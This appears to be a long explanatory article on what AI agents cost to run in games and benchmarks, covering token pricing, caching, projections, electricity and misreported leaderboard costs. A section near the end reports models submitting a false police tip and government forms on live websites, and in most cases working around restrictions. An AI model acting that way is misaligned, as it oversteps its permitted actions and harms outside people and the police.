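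Reasoning can be a large part of the bill. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens count as output even though developers can't see them. In an example from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to write a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, which cost 16.5 cents at $50 per million. The visible answer accounts for 1.5 cents of that. Reconstructing the price of a run therefore requires the token counts that the provider reported, not just the text in the run's log.

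### One turn of FireRed

Hu published the input counts for what the post calls a typical mid-run turn. The table combines them with the run's average output and the rates that Anthropic's *Pricing* listed for Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026.

| Category | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2 | $10.00 | 0.002 cents |
| Cache writes | 1,071 | $12.50 | 1.34 cents |
| Cached input | 18,683 | $1.00 | 1.87 cents |
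| Output, including reasoning | 257 | $50.00 | 1.29 cents |
| Total | 20,013 | | About 4.5 cents |

Output makes up just over 1% of the tokens but 29% of the cost. Without caching, all 19,756 input tokens would cost the full $10 per million, and the turn would come to about 21 cents.

The saving depends on playing without long pauses, because history cached at Anthropic's cheaper write rate expires after five minutes. Hu's run averaged about 12 seconds per turn, so the stored history was normally still available. After a pause of more than five minutes, the harness would have to store the whole history again, and the next turn would cost about 26 cents.

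At 4.5 cents, the turn is also more expensive than the run's average of 3.7 cents. With 18,683 tokens of history, it probably came near the end of one of the harness's 20-turn compaction cycles. A rough breakdown of the whole bill supports that:

- **Output:** 513,000 tokens at $50 per million cost $25.65.
- **Cache writes:** 2,000 turns with 1,071 tokens each, at $12.50 per million, cost about $26.78.
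- **Everything else:** The remaining $21 or so would pay for about 21 million cached tokens, or 10,500 per turn.

This split suggests that repeated history accounted for less than a third of the price. It is approximate, because Hu gave the input counts for only one turn and the remainder also includes the price of about 100 requests for summaries.

### How the history grows

That share would have been far larger without compaction, because every request includes the history. If each turn adds k tokens, the first request contains k tokens, the second 2k and the last nk. Over n turns, the harness sends:

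k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2

Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens. If the harness compacts the history every m turns, each cycle sends k·m(m+1)/2 tokens, and there are n/m cycles. The total is then k·n(m+1)/2, so doubling the number of turns only doubles the number of tokens.

The table uses Fable 5's rates and 2,000 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, close to Hu's 1,071. It leaves out the instructions, the summaries and the output.

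| Compaction | Tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 billion | $20,010 | $2,024 |
| Every 100 turns | 101 million | $1,010 | $124 |
| Every 20 turns | 21 million | $210 | $44 |

Caching makes each repeated token cheaper, but it doesn't change how fast the token count grows. In this example, compaction every 20 turns saves more than caching does, and using both reduces the cost from about $20,000 to $44.

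The first row is hypothetical, because the history would fill Fable 5's context window of a million tokens halfway through the run. With GPT-6 Astra, the price would jump much earlier, because OpenAI charges double for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a request to that model contains more than 272,000 input tokens. At 1,000 tokens per turn, every request from turn 273 onward would cost extra.

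Compacting more often, every ten turns, would reduce the tokens sent from 21 million to 11 million and save about $10 at the cached rate. But the harness would have to request 100 more summaries, and each one might omit a fact.

Every request also includes instructions and tool definitions. Hu's are short, but Anthropic's current desktop control tools add about 4,520 tokens per request on Fable 5, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Pricing*. Over 2,000 turns, that is 9 million tokens, which cost about $9 with caching and $90 without.

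Repeated history was a much larger part of Astra's Portal run. Each tool call included an average of 128,000 cached tokens, about twelve times the estimate for Hu's run, and cached input accounted for three-quarters of the $571. The other 8.4 million tokens cost $145. If they were a mixture of output and either new input or cache writes, all at standard rates, Astra produced roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million output tokens, including reasoning. That is 320 to 460 per call, not much more than Fable 5 averaged in FireRed, so most of the difference in cost per call came from the length of the history.

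### A coding session with the same pattern

Long coding sessions also resend their history. In August 2026, Willison (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, to build a game about raccoons robbing a museum. It worked for 52 minutes and used 148,000 tokens of output, 700,700 of uncached input and 32.5 million of cached input, so about 98% of the input was cached.

Willison has a subscription, and a program called AgentsView estimated the list-price cost at $23.28. The late-August rates on OpenAI's *Flagship models* give a lower figure:

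- **Uncached input:** 700,700 tokens at $4 per million cost $2.80.
- **Cached input:** 32.5 million tokens at $0.40 per million cost $13.00.
- **Output:** 148,000 tokens at $20 per million cost $2.96.

The total is $18.76, about a fifth less than AgentsView's estimate. AgentsView may have used older or non-promotional prices, or some requests may have been long enough for OpenAI's higher long-context rates. AgentsView uses its own price database, which Willison found had no entry for Fable 5 on the day that model came out. A list-price figure is therefore easier to check when its publisher also gives the rates and the date.

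By this calculation, cached input made up 69% of the session's cost even with a 90% discount. At the full rate, the same tokens would have cost about $136.

### What the same turn costs at newer rates

Providers have since made cached input much cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the price of reusing processed material by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1 but left the input and output rates unchanged. The table applies several sets of rates to the FireRed turn, the most recent from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the November version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

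| Model | New input | Cache writes | Cached input | Output | The FireRed turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $50 | 3.1 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 (assumed) | $0.20 | $40 | 2.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | 2.8 cents |
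| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | 0.7 cents |

The write rate for Fable 5.2 assumes Anthropic's usual multiplier of 1.25.

The 75% cut would have lowered the price of Hu's run by only about 21%, from $73.50 to $58, because frequent compaction had already kept the history short. At Fable 5.2's rates, the run would cost about $46. Cheaper cached input saves more on runs with longer histories. The tokens from the Portal run would cost about $286 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, half the original figure.

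The last column compares prices for a fixed number of tokens, but models differ in how many they use. Anthropic warns that its models since Opus 4.7 may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones. A model can also reason for longer or need more turns. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher rates, because it produced far fewer output tokens.

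A low price per turn can be misleading, as Hu's run with Kimi K3 shows. K3 cost $16.60 for about 2,000 turns, roughly 4.5 times less per turn than Fable 5. But the run had cost $16.45 by the time K3 reached a point in Viridian Forest that Hu considered comparable to where Fable 5 was after $21.85, so K3 was only about 25% cheaper for similar progress.

The choice of service changes the rates too. Fast mode doubles them on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours for an answer. The discount is little use for a game because each turn depends on the last, so 2,000 turns could take up to 167 days.

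### Projecting the price of a whole game

Hu stopped after 2,000 turns, so the price of a complete FireRed run has to be an extrapolation. There are two obvious ways to do it, and they give very different answers:

- **By story progress:** Hu estimated that Fable 5 had completed about 10% of the main story. $73.50 ÷ 0.10 = $735, for about 20,000 turns.
- **By the game's clock:** The clock advanced about 19 minutes, and a person takes about 25 hours to finish. 25 hours ÷ 19 minutes ≈ 79, and 79 × $73.50 ≈ $5,800, for about 158,000 turns.

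Hu's own estimate was tens of thousands of turns and "low four figures in dollars", which falls between the two. Hu said it came from the ratio of clock times, but that ratio gives well over 100,000 turns and almost $6,000. The estimate may still be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from that method.

The two projections differ by a factor of eight because a person's 25 hours include time spent reading, thinking and standing still, whereas the clock in Hu's run seems to have stopped for most of the time that the model was thinking. Hu later estimated that a person would need 2.5 to 3 hours to get as far as Fable 5 did in 19 minutes on the clock, so dividing a person's total by the model's clock time makes the remaining game look eight to nine times too long.

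The 19-minute figure may also be wrong. At 3.3 presses per turn, Fable 5 made about 6,600 presses, or one every 0.17 seconds, which seems too fast to allow for all the walking, dialogue and battle animations. Story progress is a better basis, although it depends on Hu's judgement of what counts as a tenth of the game.

Both methods assume that the rest of the game costs as much per unit of progress as the beginning, and the Pokémon Red streams show that this can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., a single building. At Hu's average of 3.7 cents per turn, those steps would have cost about $1,850, more than twice the $735 projected for the whole game. Opus 4.6 needed about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, or about $1,100 at the same price, and then got stuck. These were older models with a different harness, so the figures only roughly indicate how much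 a difficult stretch can add.

A budget in the low four figures is therefore more sensible than $735 at Fable 5's original rates, because it leaves room for one or two long delays.

Which of two games looks cheaper for the same model can also depend on whether the projection uses badges or turns. Hu found that Fable 5's run had cost $50.23 by the first badge in Pokémon Sapphire, compared with $65.40 in FireRed. Multiplying by eight badges gives about $402 for Sapphire and $523 for FireRed, excluding the final part of each game. But the Sapphire run cost more per turn, so a projection for 20,000 turns gives $939 for Sapphire and $735 for FireRed.

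Projecting the price of a full run is less reliable when the model has completed less of the game. Fable 5 spent $113.44 on 40 to 60 minutes' worth of Team Rocket Edition, which Hu thought would take a person 60 to 80 hours or more. At that rate, finishing the game would cost about $6,800 to $13,600, without allowing for mazes that might stop the model completely.

### The expected cost of a success

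A projection gives the price of one attempt, but some attempts fail. Suppose each attempt costs c and has a probability p of success. The player pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again with the same expected cost as before. If E is the expected cost of getting one success, then:

E = c + (1 − p)E, so E = c ÷ p

If a full FireRed attempt costs $735 and half of all attempts succeed, a finished game costs an average of $1,470. The formula works under these conditions:

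- Every attempt has the same chance of success, and earlier failures don't change it.
- A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one.
- Each new attempt starts from the beginning.
- The player keeps trying until one succeeds, and can tell when it has.

Long games often don't meet the second condition. If a successful attempt costs s, a failed one costs f, and the success rate is p, the expected cost of getting one success is s + f(1 − p) ÷ p. With the same 50% success rate, stopping failed attempts at $200 lowers the expected cost to $935, while letting them run to $2,000 raises it to $2,735. A good rule for when to give up can therefore save more money than switching to a cheaper model.

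The third condition does not hold when a game can be saved. If FireRed had ten equal stages, each costing $73.50 to try, and the model had a 90% chance of getting through each one, it would complete all ten in a row only 35% of the time.

| What happens after a failure | Expected cost of a finished game |
|---|---|
| The attempt still costs the full $735, and the next one starts over | $2,108 |
| The attempt stops at the failed stage, and the next one starts over | $1,373 |
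| The next attempt resumes from a save at the failed stage | $817 |

The simple formula gives the first figure, but the cost for most games with a save feature is closer to the last. A save doesn't help, though, if the model has made the game unwinnable or resumes with the same false belief that stopped it before. The attempts then aren't independent either, and the real cost could be much higher.

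Bad luck can also push the price above the average. With a success rate of 25%, a success takes four attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance that the first eight all fail. Someone who needs one finished game by a certain date should budget for more than the average number of attempts.

For most of the runs described so far, nobody knows the success rate. At the reported price, a completed game of Portal costs $571 if Astra always finishes and about $11,400 if it finishes one time in twenty. Using a middle value for the success rate tends to underestimate the cost. If the true rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, dividing $571 by the average rate of 50% gives $1,142, but the average of the two possible costs, $2,856 and $714, is $1,785. Low success rates raise the cost much more than high ones reduce it, so a few repeated runs would improve the estimate far more than a more exact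 token count.

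## Costs that the reported price leaves out

The user may have paid much less than the list-price cost of a run, and readers can't tell from either figure what the provider spent on computing. None of these three amounts includes the developer's work or any harm to other people, and they usually cover only the successful attempt.

### List price, payment and the provider's cost

The $571 in the Tom's Hardware headline about the Portal run was a list price, and the amount paid depends on how the subscription is counted. Someone who took out the $200 monthly subscription only for this run would have paid $200, while someone who had it anyway would have paid nothing extra, or about $7 if one day's share of the fee is counted.

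A provider can afford such runs if most subscribers use far less than the heaviest users do. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month. Ten of them use tokens with a list price of $600 and the other 90 use $50 worth, while computing costs the provider 60% of the list price:

- **Fees:** 100 × $200 = $20,000.
- **Tokens at list prices:** 10 × $600 + 90 × $50 = $10,500.
- **Computing:** 60% of $10,500 = $6,300.

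Each heavy user costs the provider $360, or $160 more than the fee, but the light users more than make up for it.

The 60% figure is invented. A provider might charge several times its computing cost or sell below cost to win customers, and the price list would not show which. The subscription fee doesn't show the computing cost either, because it also depends on how much other subscribers use the service.

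Price cuts are only weak evidence of the margin between a model's price and the cost of running it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If the running cost stayed the same and the new price still covered it, computing accounted for at most 20% of the original price. But computing may have become cheaper, or OpenAI may have set the new price below cost, so the original margin could have been very high or zero.

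### Labour, helpers and abandoned attempts

The reported price of a run seldom includes the developer's time, such as the hours Joel Zhang spent on Gemini's Pokémon harness. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built a shared harness, setting up a single test for AI agents could take a person-week. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost $2,000, more than three times the list price of the Portal run.

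The cost of abandoned attempts is easier to estimate if the developer keeps the logs. Hu's failed 763-turn attempt at Pokémon Crystal cost about $28, assuming the same average price per turn as the FireRed run. Adding it to the three longer runs with Claude Fable 5 raises their combined price from $281 to about $309.

A published price, such as Jev's $1.65, may leave out the cost of the tokens that helper models use. Helper models also use energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares set-ups with different numbers of agents on programming tasks. In 15 combinations of task and hardware, the multi-agent set-up never used the least energy, but it gave the best average results at finding security flaws, so the extra energy can be worthwhile.

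A local model has no token bill, but its owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Short jobs use little electricity. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a failed programming attempt on a consumer device used about 3 watt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery. The first ten steps used nearly 60% of that energy, so stopping a failing attempt saves much energy only if it happens early.

The table gives a hypothetical budget for someone's first finished game at Portal prices. The budget includes two earlier attempts that each stopped halfway, so the computer runs for 48 hours in total.

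| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finished run | List price | $571 |
| Two abandoned attempts | Half the list price each | $571 |
| Harness | 40 hours at $50 | $2,000 |
| Supervision | 5 minutes per hour at $50 an hour | $200 |
| Critic | Every 25 calls, at three times the price of a normal call | $137 |
| Electricity for the gaming PC | 0.3 kilowatts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3 |
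| Total | | $3,482 |

The total is about six times the list price of the successful run. If the developer used the same harness for ten finished games, the harness cost would fall to $200 per game and the total to $1,682.

Waiting time is harder to price. A hobbyist may not mind leaving a computer on overnight, while a studio that needs a result before releasing an update may lose more from a day's delay than it pays for tokens. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait for a success, but it doesn't reduce the token bill and can raise it, because the other attempts keep using tokens until one succeeds.

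### How publishing only successes lowers the apparent price

Accurate reports can still give a misleading price if people publish only their successes. Suppose ten hobbyists each spend $500 on a run, and only the two who finish the game post their results. Both correctly report a cost of $500, but the ten together spent $5,000, or $2,500 per finished game.

Spending limits can lower the published price further. For example, half of all attempts at a game might finish for $400, while the other half would need $1,200. With a $600 limit on each attempt, only the $400 runs finish, so $400 becomes the published price. On average, there is one failed $600 run for each finished run, so the real spending is $1,000 per finished game.

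Research software often leaves failed runs out of its reports too. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training or testing agents. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside its main score. The most common practice, in 31 cases, was to drop failures without any visible count. The audit was mainly about how failures affect scores, but a price calculated from the remaining runs also leaves out the cost of the dropped ones.

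The same audit found that some programs count tokens differently. OpenTelemetry, a tracking standard, includes cached tokens in the input total, while Anthropic lists them separately, so two programs can report token counts for the same request that differ by a factor of two.

### What repeated testing requires

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, is one of the largest efforts to record both success and cost. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, including programming and airline customer service. The testing software logged every model call and priced its tokens at 24 September 2025 rates. It also spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the testing time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

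Repeating a long game is far more expensive. The same $40,000 would pay for 70 Portal runs at list prices, or fewer than eight for each of nine models. The single Portal run used about a sixth as many tokens as the leaderboard's published logs contain in total. Even with shorter tasks, Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

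On that web-browsing test, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their success rates were only two percentage points apart. Kapoor and colleagues use this as an example of how much the harness matters, but the cheaper combination used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness may not explain the whole difference in cost.

Kapoor and colleagues also found through detailed logs that they had wasted money on a faulty harness. They had paid for many runs on the airline test before discovering that the harness's worked examples included actual test tasks, and they had to withdraw those results.

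The leaderboard's own cost column was also wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated the costs from the raw logs and found that the leaderboard had counted every token twice in 70 of 134 runs. When one layer of software calls a model through another, each layer can log the same call, and the leaderboard had added both records. One Claude Opus 4.1 run was shown as costing $149.98, but it cost $74.99 at list price. Both are plausible prices for 50 customer-service tasks, so a reader could not have spotted the error from the total.

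Liu also found an error in the success rates. One general-purpose harness often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so the software recorded those attempts as failures. Grading them raised the harness's success rate on 41 airline tasks from 30% to 43%. If a result had both errors, its reported cost per success would be about 2.9 times the correct figure (2 × 43 ÷ 30).

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but by 3 November they had not recalculated the costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) relies on the same cost column and puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. The listed costs of the runs Liu could check were 36.5% too high in total. If the same error applied here, the true figure would be closer to $590. The $40,000 total is probably too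 high for the same reason.

### Electricity per prompt and per turn

Providers don't list electricity separately in token bills, but researchers have measured it for simpler uses. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This figure includes the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes training, users' own devices and the internet connection. Counting mainly the active chips gives 0.10 watt-hours.

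Agents can use much more energy than ordinary chat. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025) measures two kinds of agent that answer factual questions by searching and reasoning in many steps. They used 22.76 to 348.41 watt-hours per question, depending on the method and the size of the model. That was 62 to 137 times as much as an ordinary chat reply from the same models, which used 0.32 to 2.55 watt-hours.

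Those figures count only the graphics processors and leave out the energy saved by processing many customers' requests together. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, argues that public estimates tend to be too high because they miss the efficiency of large services. The gap between agents and chat is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt can't simply be applied to the Portal run, because a typical chat prompt is short, while the average Portal call included about 128,000 tokens of history. Multiplying the figure by the run's 3,336 calls gives 0.8 kilowatt-hours, but this ignores the difference in length. Such long histories are normal for an agent. *TraceLab* (2026) reports a median of about 119,000 cached tokens per call for coding agents.

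The length of the history affects energy use even with caching. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula that shows why. For a request with u new input tokens, x input tokens in total and y output tokens, it has this form:

Energy = a·u + b·y·(x + y/2) + c·y

- **a·u** is the energy for processing new input. Caching reduces it because cached tokens don't count towards u.
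- **b·y·(x + y/2)** is the energy for reading stored results. The model reads the whole history again for every token it writes, including the cached part. Its own output grows from nothing to y tokens, so it adds an average of y/2.
- **c·y** is the rest of the work for each output token.

The values of a, b and c depend on the model's design. The researchers fitted the formula to measurements of 13 models on Nvidia H100 processors, with an average error of about 12%. The table shows their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it writes 247 tokens. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

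| Energy in joules | 5,000 input tokens, none cached | 68,000 input tokens, none cached | 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing new input | 88.8 | 1,207.8 | 88.8 |
| Reading stored results | 43.2 | 573.8 | 573.8 |
| Other work | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Total | 138.1 | 1,787.7 | 668.7 |

With caching, the long request needs no more energy for new input than the short one, but it still uses 4.8 times as much energy in total. In an actual measurement reported in *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), a small model used 32.8% more energy over six steps when it kept its history than when it started each step afresh.

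Cutting an agent's history doesn't always save energy, because it can stop the model from reusing text it has already processed and cached. In *The Physical Cost of Context*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent keep only its last five observations. This reduced the text sent to the model by a third, but the model had to process far more of it from scratch, and estimated energy use more than doubled. The agent also fell short of the researchers' quality standard.

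### An estimate for the Portal run

The formula allows a rough estimate for Astra's Portal run, with these assumptions:

- **Tokens:** An average call has 128,000 cached tokens, 2,100 new input tokens and 390 output tokens. The last two figures come from the earlier breakdown of the bill.
- **Energy for a small model:** For Llama 3.1 8B, the three parts of the formula come to 37, 1,733 and 10 joules. The total is 1,780 joules, or about 0.49 watt-hours per call.
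- **Model size:** Astra's size and hardware are unknown. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, a model with 70 billion parameters used about eight times as much energy as one with 8 billion. The estimate uses multiples of 1, 8 and 24.
- **Overhead:** Cooling, idle machines and other equipment multiply the energy by 2.4, the ratio between Google's broad and narrow figures.
- **Price:** The data centre pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

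| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the small model's energy | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Electricity for the run | 4 kWh | 32 kWh | 95 kWh |
| Cost of the electricity | $0.40 | $3.20 | $9.50 |

The low estimate assumes that an efficient design and shared hardware cancel out Astra's greater size. Even so, it is five times the 0.8 kilowatt-hours obtained by multiplying Google's figure, and the middle estimate is 40 times that amount.

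Running time gives a rough check on energy use. The larger model in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* used 348.41 watt-hours in 12 minutes on eight processors, an average of 1.74 kilowatts. A similar machine dedicated to the Portal run for its full length would use about 41 kilowatt-hours before overhead. Providers normally share their machines among many customers, so the run's share of the energy could be much smaller.

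The range is wide, and the true figure could still fall outside it. Reading the history accounts for 97% of the energy in this calculation, and models differ greatly in how they store that history. In one comparison by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, a more compact storage method cut the energy per output token by more than half.

Even at the high estimate, electricity comes to less than 2% of the list price. The rest has to cover hardware, buildings, staff, research and any profit, so better energy figures would be of little help in estimating the provider's margin.

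### Sharing out the energy of training

These estimates leave out training. One way to include it is to give each run a share in proportion to its use of the model:

Training share = energy used in training × energy of the run ÷ energy of all use over the model's lifetime

A run's share of the training energy depends on how much the model is used over its lifetime, which can only be forecast until the provider retires it. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite an estimate that use accounts for up to 90% of a model's lifetime energy. At 90%, training adds one-ninth to the energy of each run and raises the middle estimate from 32 to about 36 kilowatt-hours. If use accounted for only half, training would double the estimate to 64. The result also depends on whether the training total includes failed experiments and earlier versions of the model.

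One more game of Portal causes no extra training, so someone deciding whether to start a run can ignore its share of the training energy. That share should still be included when judging whether the whole technology is worth the energy it uses.

### Harm to people outside the run

Most of these games run on one person's computer and affect nobody else, but the same kind of control on a live website can harm people who never agreed to take part. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved homicide listed there. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

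Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October that Claude had sent a false homicide tip to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The site had marked it as spam, which probably limited the damage, but the police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tokens for one form probably cost a few cents at most, so the bill doesn't reflect the possible harm.

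Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before the last step. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For tests that need live websites, a harness that blocks the final submission is safer than an instruction to stop.

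Success rates can also hide harm to users. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card in tests. They also point out that web tests usually give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks someone's card details. A leak could cost a real customer far more than the price of the run.

### What a complete report should state

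Masters and colleagues propose publishing the record of every attempt together with the rules used to score it, and Liu proposes simple checks on the software that produces the figures. For a game or a desktop task, a complete report would state:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and the dates of the run
- the version of the harness, all the help it gave the model, and whether the program paused while the model was thinking
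- how many attempts the developer started, finished and abandoned, and the rule for giving up
- the number of turns and of individual inputs
- new input, cache writes, cached input and output for every model involved, including helpers and failed attempts
- a check that the total counts each model call only once
- the list-price cost, with the rates and the date they applied
- what the user actually paid, including any subscription or free credit
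- the hours people spent on the harness and on supervision, with a record of every intervention
- the wall-clock time, the time the program was actually running, and the hardware on the user's side
- the electricity used, if known, with what the figure includes and whether it is a measurement or an estimate
- any access to live websites, accounts or other people's data, and any harm that resulted
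- where to find the code and the logs, including those of failed attempts
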